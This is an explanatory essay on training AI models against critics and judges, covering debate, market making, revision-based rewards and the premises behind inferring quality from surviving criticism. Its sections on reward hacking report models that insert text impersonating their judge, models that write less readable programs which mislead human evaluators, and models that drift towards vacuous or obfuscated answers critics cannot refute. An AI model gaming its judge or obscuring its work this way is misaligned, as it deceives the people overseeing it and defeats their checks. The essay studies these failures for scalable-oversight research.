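# Training AI models to produce outputs a critic cannot improve, and the risk of obfuscation

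## Generators, critics and judges in training

Critic-based training is a way of supervising an AI model on work that people cannot easily check. A second model searches the first model's output for faults, a judge evaluates the output in light of the criticism, and the first model receives a reward if the judge still accepts its output. Developers need a method like this when an output is long, plausible and possibly wrong in one place, as computer programs often are.

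Software teams normally have a colleague read each proposed change to a program before it takes effect. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 about how this review works now that AI tools write much of the code. One interviewee recalled an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would have damaged the way users view their mail about 99 percent of the time. The team noticed only after the change had gone in. Of the developers who answered the relevant survey questions, 47 percent said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time, and 27 percent said they found subtly incorrect code that often. Such code may pass its tests, in which case only someone who knows the wider system will see the harm.

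People already use AI models to review some code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose management had ordered staff to double output with AI. The load on each reviewer doubled, and within months automated review covered more changes than human review did. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that autonomous systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. In these cases a model criticises finished work. An AI developer can also use the criticism during training to decide which outputs to reinforce, and the criticism then affects what the model being trained learns to produce.

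### Training on a judge's score

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats. The reward is the only measure of quality in this process, so what the model learns depends heavily on where the reward comes from.

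In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and its scores are used to train the model that produces the outputs. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model reads and judges each output. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about work at Google DeepMind, gives practical reasons for using a model as judge. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), which no person can read quickly. Even in programming, where tests exist, no test can determine whether code will be easy to maintain.

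Every such judge makes mistakes. These may do little damage early in training, because the model has not yet adapted to them. But the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, including wrong outputs that the judge overrates. Once it becomes hard to improve at the task, exploiting the judge's mistakes may be an easier way to raise the reward. Raising the reward without doing the task better is called reward hacking.

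Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained further reward models on its labels, and then optimised outputs against these imperfect copies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the result as a gold score that first rose with the square root of the distance between the optimised model and the original, then stalled or fell beyond some point. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved. The 2026 paper adds a limit that depends on data. If K is the distance allowed and M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(K, log M). Because of the logarithm, a developer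 has to square the number of comparisons to make use of twice the distance.

A model can exploit a language-model judge quite blatantly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the DeepMind post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the runs without a critic, reward on held-out problems kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then declined. The model had learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such commentary 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

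Human judges are open to subtler versions of the same problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward was meant to mimic the human evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. Students with programming experience then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. They approved programs written after the model's training 14.3 percentage points more often than those written before it, although correctness had barely improved, and their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. The trained model wrote less readable programs and made fewer of the common errors that people look for. A two-test reward is crude, and the size of the effect may not carry over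 to current systems. The result is still relevant to critics because the programs became harder to check without anyone asking for that.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless developers add something to prevent it. One candidate is a critic that trains alongside the model.

### What each player sees and earns

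A critic turns the arrangement into a game with three roles. The generator is the model that produces answers, and the one that developers want to improve. Papers also call it the prover, proposer, actor or "Alice". The critic, sometimes "Bob", looks for flaws in the answer or proposes changes to it. The judge, a person or a model, reads both and gives the verdict that sets the reward. The version that Kenton and colleagues used is typical:

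| Role | What it sees | What it earns |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | The question | r, the share of the judge's votes in favour of its answer |
| Critic | The question and the generator's visible answer | 1 − r |
| Judge | The question, the answer and the critique | Nothing; its weights stay fixed |

The judge votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes go to the generator, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. A single model plays both the generator and the critic, under different prompts, and each has private reasoning that the other and the judge never see. After training, the developers keep only the generator's first answer. The critic is meant to make the reward more accurate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that it may lie during training, as long as the generator's answers are correct. Other designs add a rebuttal by the generator, or reward the critic only for flaws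 that an independent check confirms.

The case for a critic starts from the fact that refuting an answer tends to take less effort than producing a correct one. A program has to behave correctly on every input, but a critic can refute it with one input on which it fails, and a judge can check that input by running the program. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that evaluating an answer is generally easier than producing one because only producing it requires searching a vast space of possibilities. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on early critique models at OpenAI, adds in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that confirming a bug is much easier than finding it once someone has named the faulty line and an input that exposes it. Critiques do seem to help human readers find flaws. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), evaluators of summaries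 found 50 percent more flaws when they could read a model's critiques.

This advantage has exceptions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one evaluation that found no gap between generating and verifying on factual questions, and another in which models generated better than they verified. A failed search for errors is also weaker evidence than a successful one. One confirmed error shows that a program is wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that passing every available check indicates only that none of the checked failures turned up. A generator rewarded for surviving criticism therefore learns from the weaker kind of evidence.

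### The debate proposal of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea of training models to argue against each other before a weaker judge in *AI safety via debate*, written at OpenAI. They ordered tasks by how much help a human supervisor needs. People can do some tasks themselves, and a model can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are ones people cannot do but can judge, such as whether a simulated robot has performed a backflip. For harder tasks, a person needs a second model to point out flaws in the answer. These alleged flaws may also be wrong, so the first model must be able to reply, and so on, which leads naturally to a debate.

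"AI safety via debate" describes a game in which two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and one model's gain is the other's loss. In one example, the models, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob counters with Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The human has to assess only one point at a time, although the full case for either destination involves a great many. In a version with only two turns, and a judge who can rank any two destinations, Alice wins only if she opens with a place that Bob cannot improve on.

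Irving and his co-authors made the intuition exact using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm H that returns yes or no. With no help, H can settle only questions it can compute directly, written H(q). If a model may supply a supporting statement x, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which asserts that some x passes the check. These questions make up the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. If an opponent may then reply with any y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so x has to hold up against every possible reply. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

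Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes there are up to a very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After a modest number of rounds, the dispute is down to whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. The procedure depends heavily on Bob, who has to know at every split which half contains the error.

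The theorem assumes perfect play. Irving and his colleagues left open whether real training gets near it and whether human judges are good enough. Their central claim was that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they said that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. In their toy experiment, a classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent when an honest and a dishonest player, each committed in advance to a digit, took turns choosing them. The players used a search algorithm and no language. Researchers did not train capable language models in such games until years later.

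### How experiments measure the result

To find out what a training method did, researchers need ground truth, an independent record of which answers are correct. Most experiments therefore use mathematics and programming. Kenton and colleagues compare the generator's final answer with a reference answer, and researchers studying code run the program against a set of tests.

In the runs with a judge, the researchers withhold the answer key from the generator, the critic and the judge, and it does not affect the reward. This imitates the tasks for which people would actually want a critic, such as open-ended research, where no key exists. The researchers then use the key to measure accuracy and compare it with reward over the course of training. If both rise together, the generator is learning the task. If reward rises while accuracy falls, it is learning to get high scores from the judge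 without getting the answers right. A developer without a key can see only the reward, and so cannot tell when to stop training.

Answer keys also have faults. A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that code may pass the available tests but fail on inputs they omit. Automatic checkers sometimes reject a correct answer because of how it is written. Testing on mathematics may also make the method look better than it is, since a judge can probably tell sound arguments from plausible ones more easily there than in matters of taste or value.

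When developers do have a key, they can train on it directly. This is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR): an automatic checker compares each answer with the reference, or runs the code, and its verdict is the reward. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) calls it the dominant recipe for training mathematical reasoning after a model's initial training. In experiments with critics it usually serves as the upper reference line, an estimate of what the same generator could reach with a nearly faultless judge. Training on the judge alone gives the lower line. Researchers can then express a method's success as a share of the distance between them:

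(accuracy with the critic − accuracy with the judge alone) ÷ (accuracy with RLVR − accuracy with the judge alone)

Kenton and colleagues estimate this share at about 45 percent for debate training by comparing peak accuracies. The upper line is approximate because RLVR can also overfit its training problems.

Full training runs are expensive, so some researchers use a cheaper substitute called best-of-n, in which they draw n answers from an unchanged model and keep the one the judge scores highest. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever raises the judge's score. Suppose a model has produced a pool of N answers, ranked by score from 1 (lowest) to N. If researchers draw n of them at random with replacement, the answer at rank k wins with probability (k/N)ⁿ − ((k−1)/N)ⁿ. In a pool of 50, the top-ranked answer has a 2 percent chance of selection at n = 1 and about 18 percent at n = 10.

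Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used the technique in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). On a set of ten programming questions, selecting harder for the judge's approval made the chosen programs win more often but less accurate. Adding a critic removed the effect. Selection can therefore reproduce reward hacking without any training, but it can only pick from answers the model already gives. A trick that works across thousands of questions, such as impersonating the judge, may need training before it becomes common.

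An answer can survive criticism because it is right, because the critic cannot find its flaws, or because the generator has persuaded the judge despite them. All three earn the same reward, so rewarding outputs that survive criticism may yield better outputs or just outputs that are harder to criticise.

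## What it means that a critic cannot improve an output

An output can survive criticism in at least four senses: the critic has no objection that persuades the judge, it cannot prove any flaw, it has no revision that the judge prefers to the original, or nothing it adds changes the judge's mind. These criteria usually give the same result for ordinary answers, but they differ for empty answers and answers too tangled to check, which are the most likely to cause trouble in training.

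All four are relative to a particular critic, judge, and budget of attempts, words or time. A better critic or a longer search may find a way to improve the same output.

### No winning objection

Let a be an output, c a critique, and J(a, c) the judge's score for the output after reading the critique, from 0 to 1. The critic looks for the critique that lowers the score most, so the generator's aim is

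max over a of [ min over c of J(a, c) ].

Arcadia Alignment describes the solution as the answer that survives the strongest critique. The maximisation picks whichever answer scores highest after its strongest critique, even when every available answer is bad. It would pick an answer that scores 0.2 if all the others scored lower. Saying that an output passes therefore requires a threshold, such as a score of at least 0.5 after the strongest critique.

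No real critic searches every possible critique, so in practice the minimum covers only the critiques that the critic finds within a budget of m attempts. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of finding the critique that defeats the answer, ten attempts find it about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The generator has its own budget, n, and Arcadia varies the two separately.

One of Arcadia's examples shows how much can depend on the search. A model had to write a program for the average number of steps that a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. It guessed a formula that fitted the one sample in the problem. In a weak critique, the critic tested some small cases and wrongly confirmed the formula's answer of 6 for two arms of length one. The judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59 percent. A stronger critique used the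 same case but gave the right answer as 4, and the judge's score fell to zero. The true value is 5, because one step takes the walk to the end of one arm and it then needs four more on average to reach the other. The stronger critique was right that the program fails on this input but wrong about the correct answer. J measures only what the judge accepts, and a judge could just as readily accept a faulty argument for a false verdict.

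On another problem, even the strongest critic failed. The program relied on a search method that is reliable only if costs first fall and then rise. The critic identified this weakness, but the program gave the right result on every input the critic worked through. Selecting more heavily for strong critiques on that problem made the chosen programs less accurate.

### No provable flaw

A validator that checks objections can limit the role of persuasion. *RLAC* (2025), which trains a generator against a critic in this way, starts from a set of requirements C(q) for each question q. In a biography, one requirement might be that the year of birth is right. In a program, one might be that it handles empty input. Let R(q, a, c) be 1 if output a meets requirement c, and 0 if it does not. A fully correct output meets them all, so the product of all the R values is 1. Since each value is 0 or 1,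 this is the same as

min over c in C(q) of R(q, a, c) = 1.

The minimum suggests a shortcut. One failed requirement settles the matter, so a critic can name the requirement most likely to fail and the validator can check that one alone. The aim becomes

max over generators of [ min over critics of the average of R(q, a, c) ].

*RLAC* treats this as equivalent to the original goal. The two are equivalent if the critic finds a failed requirement whenever one exists and the validator makes no mistakes. With a weaker critic, the reward is too high, because the average over the requirements it names cannot be lower than the minimum. For example, a program that meets 99 of its 100 requirements is wrong and should get a reward of 0, but it gets 0.99 on average if the critic names requirements at random.

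A good validator protects the generator from spurious critiques, but it can also reject a critique that has found a real error. If the critic claimed that the star network needs 4 steps, a validator would have to reject the claim, even though the program really is wrong on that input. The set of requirements also limits the critic. If the set contains only test inputs, the critic cannot object that nobody will be able to maintain the code.

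### No preferred revision

Some outputs contain no error and are still worse than they could be. To detect this, a judge can compare the output with a rewrite. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, set up a game in which a Leader gives an answer y, and a Follower reads it and writes another answer y′. Write p(y ≻ y′) for the probability that the judge prefers y. Leaving out penalty terms that keep both models close to their starting points, the aim is

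max over Leaders of [ min over Followers of the average of p(y ≻ y′) ].

A single output a has no preferred revision if p(a ≻ b) is at least ½ for every b in Rev(a), the set of rewrites that the critic can prompt. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares critic rewards, one of which is a practical measure of this. A judge gives 1 if the revised response is better than the original, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse. An output is unimprovable on this measure if no critique earns more than 0.5. The judge does not see the critique, so an eloquent critique earns no extra reward unless it leads to a better revision.

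Whether an output is unimprovable depends on how far the rewrites in Rev(a) can depart from the original. An output is locally unimprovable if the judge prefers none of the versions within k changes of it, and globally unimprovable if the judge prefers no other output at all. Imagine six drafts in a row, with qualities 3, 6, 4, 2, 7 and 9, and a critic whose comments can move the writer only to a neighbouring draft. The second draft, with quality 6, is locally unimprovable because its neighbours score 3 and 4. The sixth, with quality 9, is unimprovable too. If the reward is for having no preferred revision, both drafts earn it in full, so the generator has no incentive to move from the second to the sixth. A critic that could prompt a move of three places would take the writer from the second draft to the fifth, with quality 7.

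Long outputs probably often have this structure. Line-by-line comments may be unable to further improve a proof that works through forty separate cases, even though a one-page proof by another method exists. Switching methods means discarding the whole proof, and the first attempt at the new one may be worse. Similarly, if Bob in the holiday debate could only have suggested a different hotel, Alice could have won by proposing the best hotel in a dull town.

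*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the global form. It looks for a policy, meaning a model's whole distribution over answers, that the judge prefers at least half the time to any other policy. The target is a distribution because a single best answer may not exist. Pásztor and colleagues illustrate this with the Condorcet paradox, in which three groups of people rank three options:

- the first group prefers A to B and B to C;
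- the second prefers B to C and C to A;
- the third prefers C to A and A to B.

If the groups are the same size, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever of the three the generator offers, the critic can offer another that most people prefer. If the generator instead picks among the three at random, with equal chances, it ties on average with whatever the critic offers.

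The Leader's maximisation still selects an option. Suppose the groups make up 40, 35 and 25 percent of the population. In their worst pairwise comparisons, A gets 40 percent of the vote, B gets 35 and C gets 25, so the Leader chooses A. A's worst loss is the smallest of the three, but A can still be improved, because 60 percent of people prefer C to it.

### No change of mind

The remaining definition looks at whether the judge's opinion has settled. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed training a model to predict what a person will think once an adversary has run out of arguments. In the simplest version, the question has a yes-or-no answer. The generator is a predictor, M, whose output is a probability, and the adversary is the critic. Training on one question goes as follows:

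1. M states the probability p₁ that the human judge will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
2. The adversary writes an argument intended to move M's prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
3. M reads the argument and states a new probability, p₂.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with the earlier arguments in view, until the predictions stop changing or the rounds run out.
5. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final estimate.
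6. The training algorithm penalises M for the gap between its predictions and that estimate. It rewards the adversary at each step for the size of the change it caused, |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|.

After training, developers keep M and discard the adversary. For open questions, M predicts a distribution over all the answers the person might write. An answer p passes if no argument the adversary can produce moves p by more than a small amount ε.

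The name "market making" comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens. Suppose a share costs 40 cents, and a trader can do something that raises the event's probability to 60 percent. A dollar buys 2.5 shares, which are worth $1.50 on average after the trader acts. If the price stays the same while such traders are active, they presumably have no profitable action left. Hubinger replaces actions with arguments, so a stable prediction should be what the person would believe after hearing every argument for and against.

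This works only if the adversary is myopic, Hubinger's term for maximising the reward at each step without regard to later steps. An adversary that planned ahead could earn more in total by releasing its information in small pieces or holding back a rebuttal. For example, moving M from 0.2 to 0.8, back to 0.3 and up to 0.8 again earns 1.6, whereas making the whole case at once earns 0.6.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a version of the procedure on existing models without training them, with the same model playing both parts. The exchange ended when the last three predictions lay within 0.2 of each other, or after ten judgments. Under this rule the sequence 0.42, 0.51, 0.60 counts as settled, even though the answer has changed from no to yes. The change in accuracy from the model's first prediction varied widely. The 8-billion-parameter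 Qwen3 model gained 13.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost 3.3 points on a set of everyday ethical dilemmas. Gho and colleagues assumed that both sides act in good faith, which an adversary trained to move opinions could not be expected to do.

Readers of Hubinger's post raised two opposite worries. One was that a person may stop changing their mind while still wrong. Hubinger accepted that false arguments might convince people more than true ones. The other was that the person's opinion may never settle, even on the truth. One commenter imagined a judge who can look at only one of many coin flips at a time, and who estimates the number of heads as the heads seen so far plus half of the unseen flips. Each flip the adversary reveals moves this estimate up or down by half a head. By revealing one random flip per turn, the adversary can keep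 the estimate moving until the flips run out, without saying anything false. More generally, there is no stable answer if the adversary can always say something that shifts the judge's opinion. Hubinger replied that a misleading argument brings no lasting gain if another argument can undo it. The commenter pointed out that both arguments then have to fit into the transcript.

The budget may also need to be much larger than in debate. Suppose a judge who can add only two numbers at a time needs the sum of N numbers. In debate, repeated halving, as in the prime-counting example, finds an error among a million numbers in about 20 rounds. In market making, the judge cannot rely on an unproved subtotal, so the arguments have to build up the sum in roughly N steps. Hubinger's remedy was to let the arguments cite M's own predictions for the two halves of the list. One step is then enough if M already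 gets shorter lists right, but this condition is hard to meet for questions that do not break down into simpler ones.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, generalised market making from forecasts to any decision. Copies of one model take turns to give information to a person who has to make a choice. After the nth contribution, the mechanism records dₙ, the choice the person would make at that point. When the contributions stop, the person uses everything they have heard to estimate how much each one helped. The reward is the expected value of

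Rₙ = U(dₙ) − U(dₙ₋₁) − price of contribution n,

where U is the value of a choice to the person. An argument that moves opinion in the wrong direction now loses reward if a later contribution exposes it. Without hindsight, half-truths can pay. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster puts an event at 10 percent. A persuasive claim raises this to 40 percent, and further context would bring it down to 20. A seller who earns more the more useful the information looks at the time will give the claim and leave out the context. Under the new mechanism, another copy can earn a reward by supplying it.

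Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call information "inextensible" when no later copy can gain by adding to it, because any otherwise worthwhile addition would prompt an effective reply. They prove that, in equilibrium, the first copy gives the inextensible information with the highest immediate value and the others add nothing.

This may still not be the best information. Suppose that a person leans towards option 0, and that an easily produced fact shows option 1 to be better by one unit of value. A second easily produced fact appears to refute the first. A third would answer the refutation, but producing it would take resources worth 100 units. Nobody will use that much to defend a gain of 1, so the first copy does not make the true case for option 1. When the necessary argument takes too many resources to produce, criticism can remove a good answer as well as let through a bad one.

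### Four awkward cases

The definitions differ most on outputs that are not simply right or wrong.

| Output | No winning objection | No provable flaw | No preferred revision | No change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but clumsy proof | Passes if the judge scores only correctness | Passes | Fails if the critic can prompt a neater version | Passes |
| Vacuous answer | Passes if the judge looks only for errors | Passes unless a requirement demands content | Fails | Usually fails |
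| Matter of taste | Depends on the judge | Passes | Every option may fail | May never settle |
| Correct proof that nobody can follow | Passes if an objection must name an error | Passes | Passes if the critic cannot write a clearer version | May settle on "unsure" |

Whether to penalise the clumsy proof depends on what the developer wants. A developer who needs to know whether a theorem is true has no reason to penalise clumsiness, but one who wants a textbook does, and has to compare revisions or add style to the requirements.

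A vague answer such as "It depends on many factors" contains nothing to refute. A generator can move towards such answers gradually by leaving out dates, figures and other details that a critic could challenge. In its biography experiments, *RLAC* instructed the generator to write either four or eight sentences and counted correct facts as well as incorrect ones, which makes this kind of omission easier to notice. Comparing revisions catches it directly, because the judge will prefer almost any version with accurate content. In market making, the equivalent of a vague answer is a prediction of 50 percent, which any relevant argument will move. If no evidence bears on the question, 50 percent may be both stable and right.

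On matters of taste, a validator approves every option and so gives the generator no guidance. Preferences do give guidance, but they may lead the generator in a cycle. A person with consistent tastes can still have a favourite that no revision beats. The cycle in the Condorcet example appears only when the judge is an average over people who disagree.

The proof that nobody can follow is the most difficult case, because a critic cannot point to an error in it or suggest a clearer wording. The judge's opinion may be perfectly stable only because no argument on either side can change it, so stability has to be distinguished from approval. An equally impenetrable proof with a mistake in it would get the same result in every column. Both proofs are opaque outputs, meaning that the critic cannot locate or demonstrate their flaws, if they have any, within its budget. Checkability, a stricter target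 studied in prover-verifier games, requires a verifier to accept correct solutions and reject all incorrect ones.

### An invented example

The following example uses invented numbers to show how these differences affect training. Suppose a generator gives four kinds of answer, and a judge accepts an objection to 5 percent of the clear and correct ones (always a spurious objection), 90 percent of the plainly wrong ones, 3 percent of the tangled and wrong ones, and 1 percent of the vacuous ones. If the generator gets a reward of 1 when the judge accepts no objection and 0 otherwise, its average reward for each kind of answer is 1 minus the rate of accepted objections. The table gives this reward under the original critic and after three successive changes.

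| Answer | Original critic | Stronger critic | "I cannot follow this" also counts | "This does not answer the question" also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Plainly wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tangled and wrong | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Vacuous | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

With the original critic, training rewards vacuous answers most, tangled ones slightly less, and clear and correct ones slightly less again. In a simple model of training, the share of each kind of answer is proportional to e^(t × r), where r is its reward and t is the amount of training. If these three kinds and plainly wrong answers each start at 25 percent, the plainly wrong answers soon disappear and the share of correct answers rises to about 31 percent. It then falls, reaching 9 percent after about 17 times as much training as it took to reach the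 peak. The average reward rises throughout, and an accuracy check early in training would also show improvement.

Now suppose a stronger critic catches 60 percent of the tangled answers and nothing else changes. Their reward drops to 0.40, well below that of the clear answers. Clear answers earn more than tangled ones once the critic catches more than 5 percent of the tangled ones, because it raises spurious objections to 5 percent of clear answers, so reducing those objections would also help. But the stronger critic does nothing about vacuous answers. In the same model of training, the share of correct answers peaks at 43 percent and then falls again.

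In the third column, the judge also accepts "I cannot follow this" as an objection. Suppose this raises the rate of accepted objections to 90 percent for tangled answers and to 8 percent for clear ones, since some readers will find even clear answers difficult. The critic no longer has to find the error in a tangled answer. However, vacuous answers still earn the highest reward because they are easy to follow. Clear and correct answers earn the highest reward only when the judge also accepts "This does not answer the question", which is assumed here to succeed against 95 percent of vacuous answers.

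Both rules have drawbacks. A critic can say "I cannot follow this" about any answer, and no test input can disprove the complaint. If the judge accepted it as often against clear answers as against convoluted ones, the rule would give the generator no reason to write clearly. Even a judge who applies the rule well will reject hard-to-follow answers, including correct ones. If the only correct answer the generator can produce is convoluted, it will therefore get a higher reward for a clear answer with an error the critic misses.

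## The argument that surviving criticism shows quality

The case for training against a critic depends on inferring that an output is probably good because it survived criticism. This inference requires five premises.

- P1: If an output has a material flaw, the critic finds it.
- P2: If the critic finds a flaw, it can show the flaw to the judge.
- P3: The judge accepts real objections and rejects spurious ones.
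- P4: Training explores enough for both models to reach the equilibrium that the designers intended.
- P5: The judge's criterion covers everything the developers want.

If an output has a material flaw, the critic finds it (P1) and shows it to the judge (P2), the judge accepts the objection (P3), and the generator loses its reward. An output that keeps its reward therefore has no material flaw by the judge's criterion, and if that criterion covers everything the developers want (P5), the output is good. The argument also needs P4 because it assumes that both models play well. A critic that has never learned to look for a certain kind of flaw will miss it, however capable it is in other ways.

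Without P1 and P2, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that this critic could not show this judge any remaining flaw within its budget. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compare the target to the complexity theory problem of finding an answer with "no recognizable critique", but an answer can meet that standard and still have flaws that nobody can recognise.

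Small shortfalls in the premises compound. Suppose the critic finds 90 percent of flaws, can demonstrate 90 percent of those it finds, and persuades the judge with 90 percent of its demonstrations. Then 27 percent of flawed outputs survive. If half of all outputs are flawed and the judge never accepts a spurious objection, about one in five surviving outputs is flawed.

### Finding a flaw and showing it to a reader

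Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of P1 and P2. They fine-tuned language models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the passage was a story about a quiet king, set in the video game Minecraft. The summary placed it in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention the game. A single model learned both tasks, so any information the generator had about its mistakes should also have been available to the critic. The models learned by imitating people's examples, without reinforcement learning.

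They also learned to make two yes-or-no judgments. *Critiqueability* is whether an answer contains any flaw, and *helpfulness* is whether a given critique identifies a real one. A model's critiqueability score is the probability it assigns to "yes", divided by the total probability it assigns to "yes" and "no". In the training data, an answer counted as critiqueable if a human labeller had written at least one critique of it, so an answer whose flaws the labeller missed counted as uncritiqueable.

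To find out whether the critiques helped readers, the researchers asked labellers to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others first saw eight of the model's critiques. The researchers had asked the writers of some summaries to include a serious but hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Labellers working alone found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time, and those who saw the critiques found it 45 percent of the time. The writers who planted the flaws judged 71 percent of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, against 73 percent for the others, so the help did not noticeably lower the labellers' standards. The critic brought both premises closer to being true, but even labellers who had its help missed the planted flaw more often than they found it, in a task that takes a person about ten minutes at most.

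Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. Labellers found no fault in fewer than 15 percent of the weakest model's outputs and in more than 30 percent of the strongest model's. Even when a labeller had found a fault in a summary, the models were less likely to write a helpful critique of it if it came from a larger model. But the ability to criticise improved faster with size than the ability to avoid criticism, so larger models were better at criticising their own work than smaller models were at criticising theirs. The researchers did not regard this as a fundamental trend, and did not know whether it would last if both the generator and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

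Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) later found the same difficulty with strong generators. In *Variation in Verification*, they had 15 models solve problems with known answers and judge one another's solutions. The models accepted wrong solutions more often when stronger models had written them. With strong generators, and on very easy or very hard problems, filtering solutions with GPT-4o helped little, and a 7-billion-parameter model did about as well. None of the generators had been trained against the models that judged them.

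More recent models still miss subtle errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models can catch wrong citations in legal documents. The models caught nearly all the easy errors, but on the hardest examples they caught between 36.5 and 60.6 percent in one collection and between 51.5 and 82.7 percent in another. Higher detection rates came with more false alarms. In *RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts false premises into users' requests for recommendations, 11 models noticed about half of the false premises on average. Once a model had noticed one, it could usually locate it and choose a sensible response. The weak step was finding the flaw, which is P1, although the flaws were in users' requests and not in a generator's answers. The most serious challenge to P1 comes from obfuscated arguments, in which neither the author nor the opponent can locate the error.

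### Gaps between generating, discriminating and critiquing

A model may be able to tell that an output is poor without being able to say why. To study this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generating an answer (G), discriminating good answers from poor ones (D), and writing a critique that shows a person what is wrong (C). People also have gaps between these abilities. For example, someone who can smile well for a photograph may struggle to explain why another smile looks false.

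The researchers measured all three on one scale by using best-of-n with two answers:

1. For G, they took the average quality of a single answer.
2. For D, they drew two answers and kept the one with the lower critiqueability score.
3. For C, they had the model criticise both answers, asked a person whether each critique was valid and how severe the problem was, and kept the answer with the less serious valid critique.

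They could then compare the chosen answer with an ordinary one. If no two answers tie in quality, a perfect chooser scores 75 percent, because half the time it picks the ordinary answer itself, which counts as a tie, and half the time it picks the other answer, which counts as a win. Choosing at random scores 50 percent.

| Gap | Calculation | What a positive gap means |
|---|---|---|
| Generator–discriminator (GD) | D − G | The model can pick out the better of its own answers |
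| Generator–critique (GC) | C − G | Its critiques help a person pick the better answer |
| Critique–discriminator (CD) | D − C | It picks better by its own score than a person does using its critiques |

The GD and GC gaps were positive wherever the models could do the task. For summaries, the CD gap was also positive and stayed about the same as models grew, so larger models apparently still had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques. But part of the gap may arise because a discriminator can learn to recognise the writing style of a labeller who tends to write poor summaries, without detecting any particular flaw.

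The CD gap was negative on two artificial tasks: adding six-digit numbers, where a critique had to name a wrong digit and its correct value, and answering reading-comprehension questions. This was possible because the critic could guess and a reliable check discarded the wrong guesses. A trustworthy judge can therefore learn more from a critic than the critic could establish alone, but an unreliable judge may accept some of the wrong guesses.

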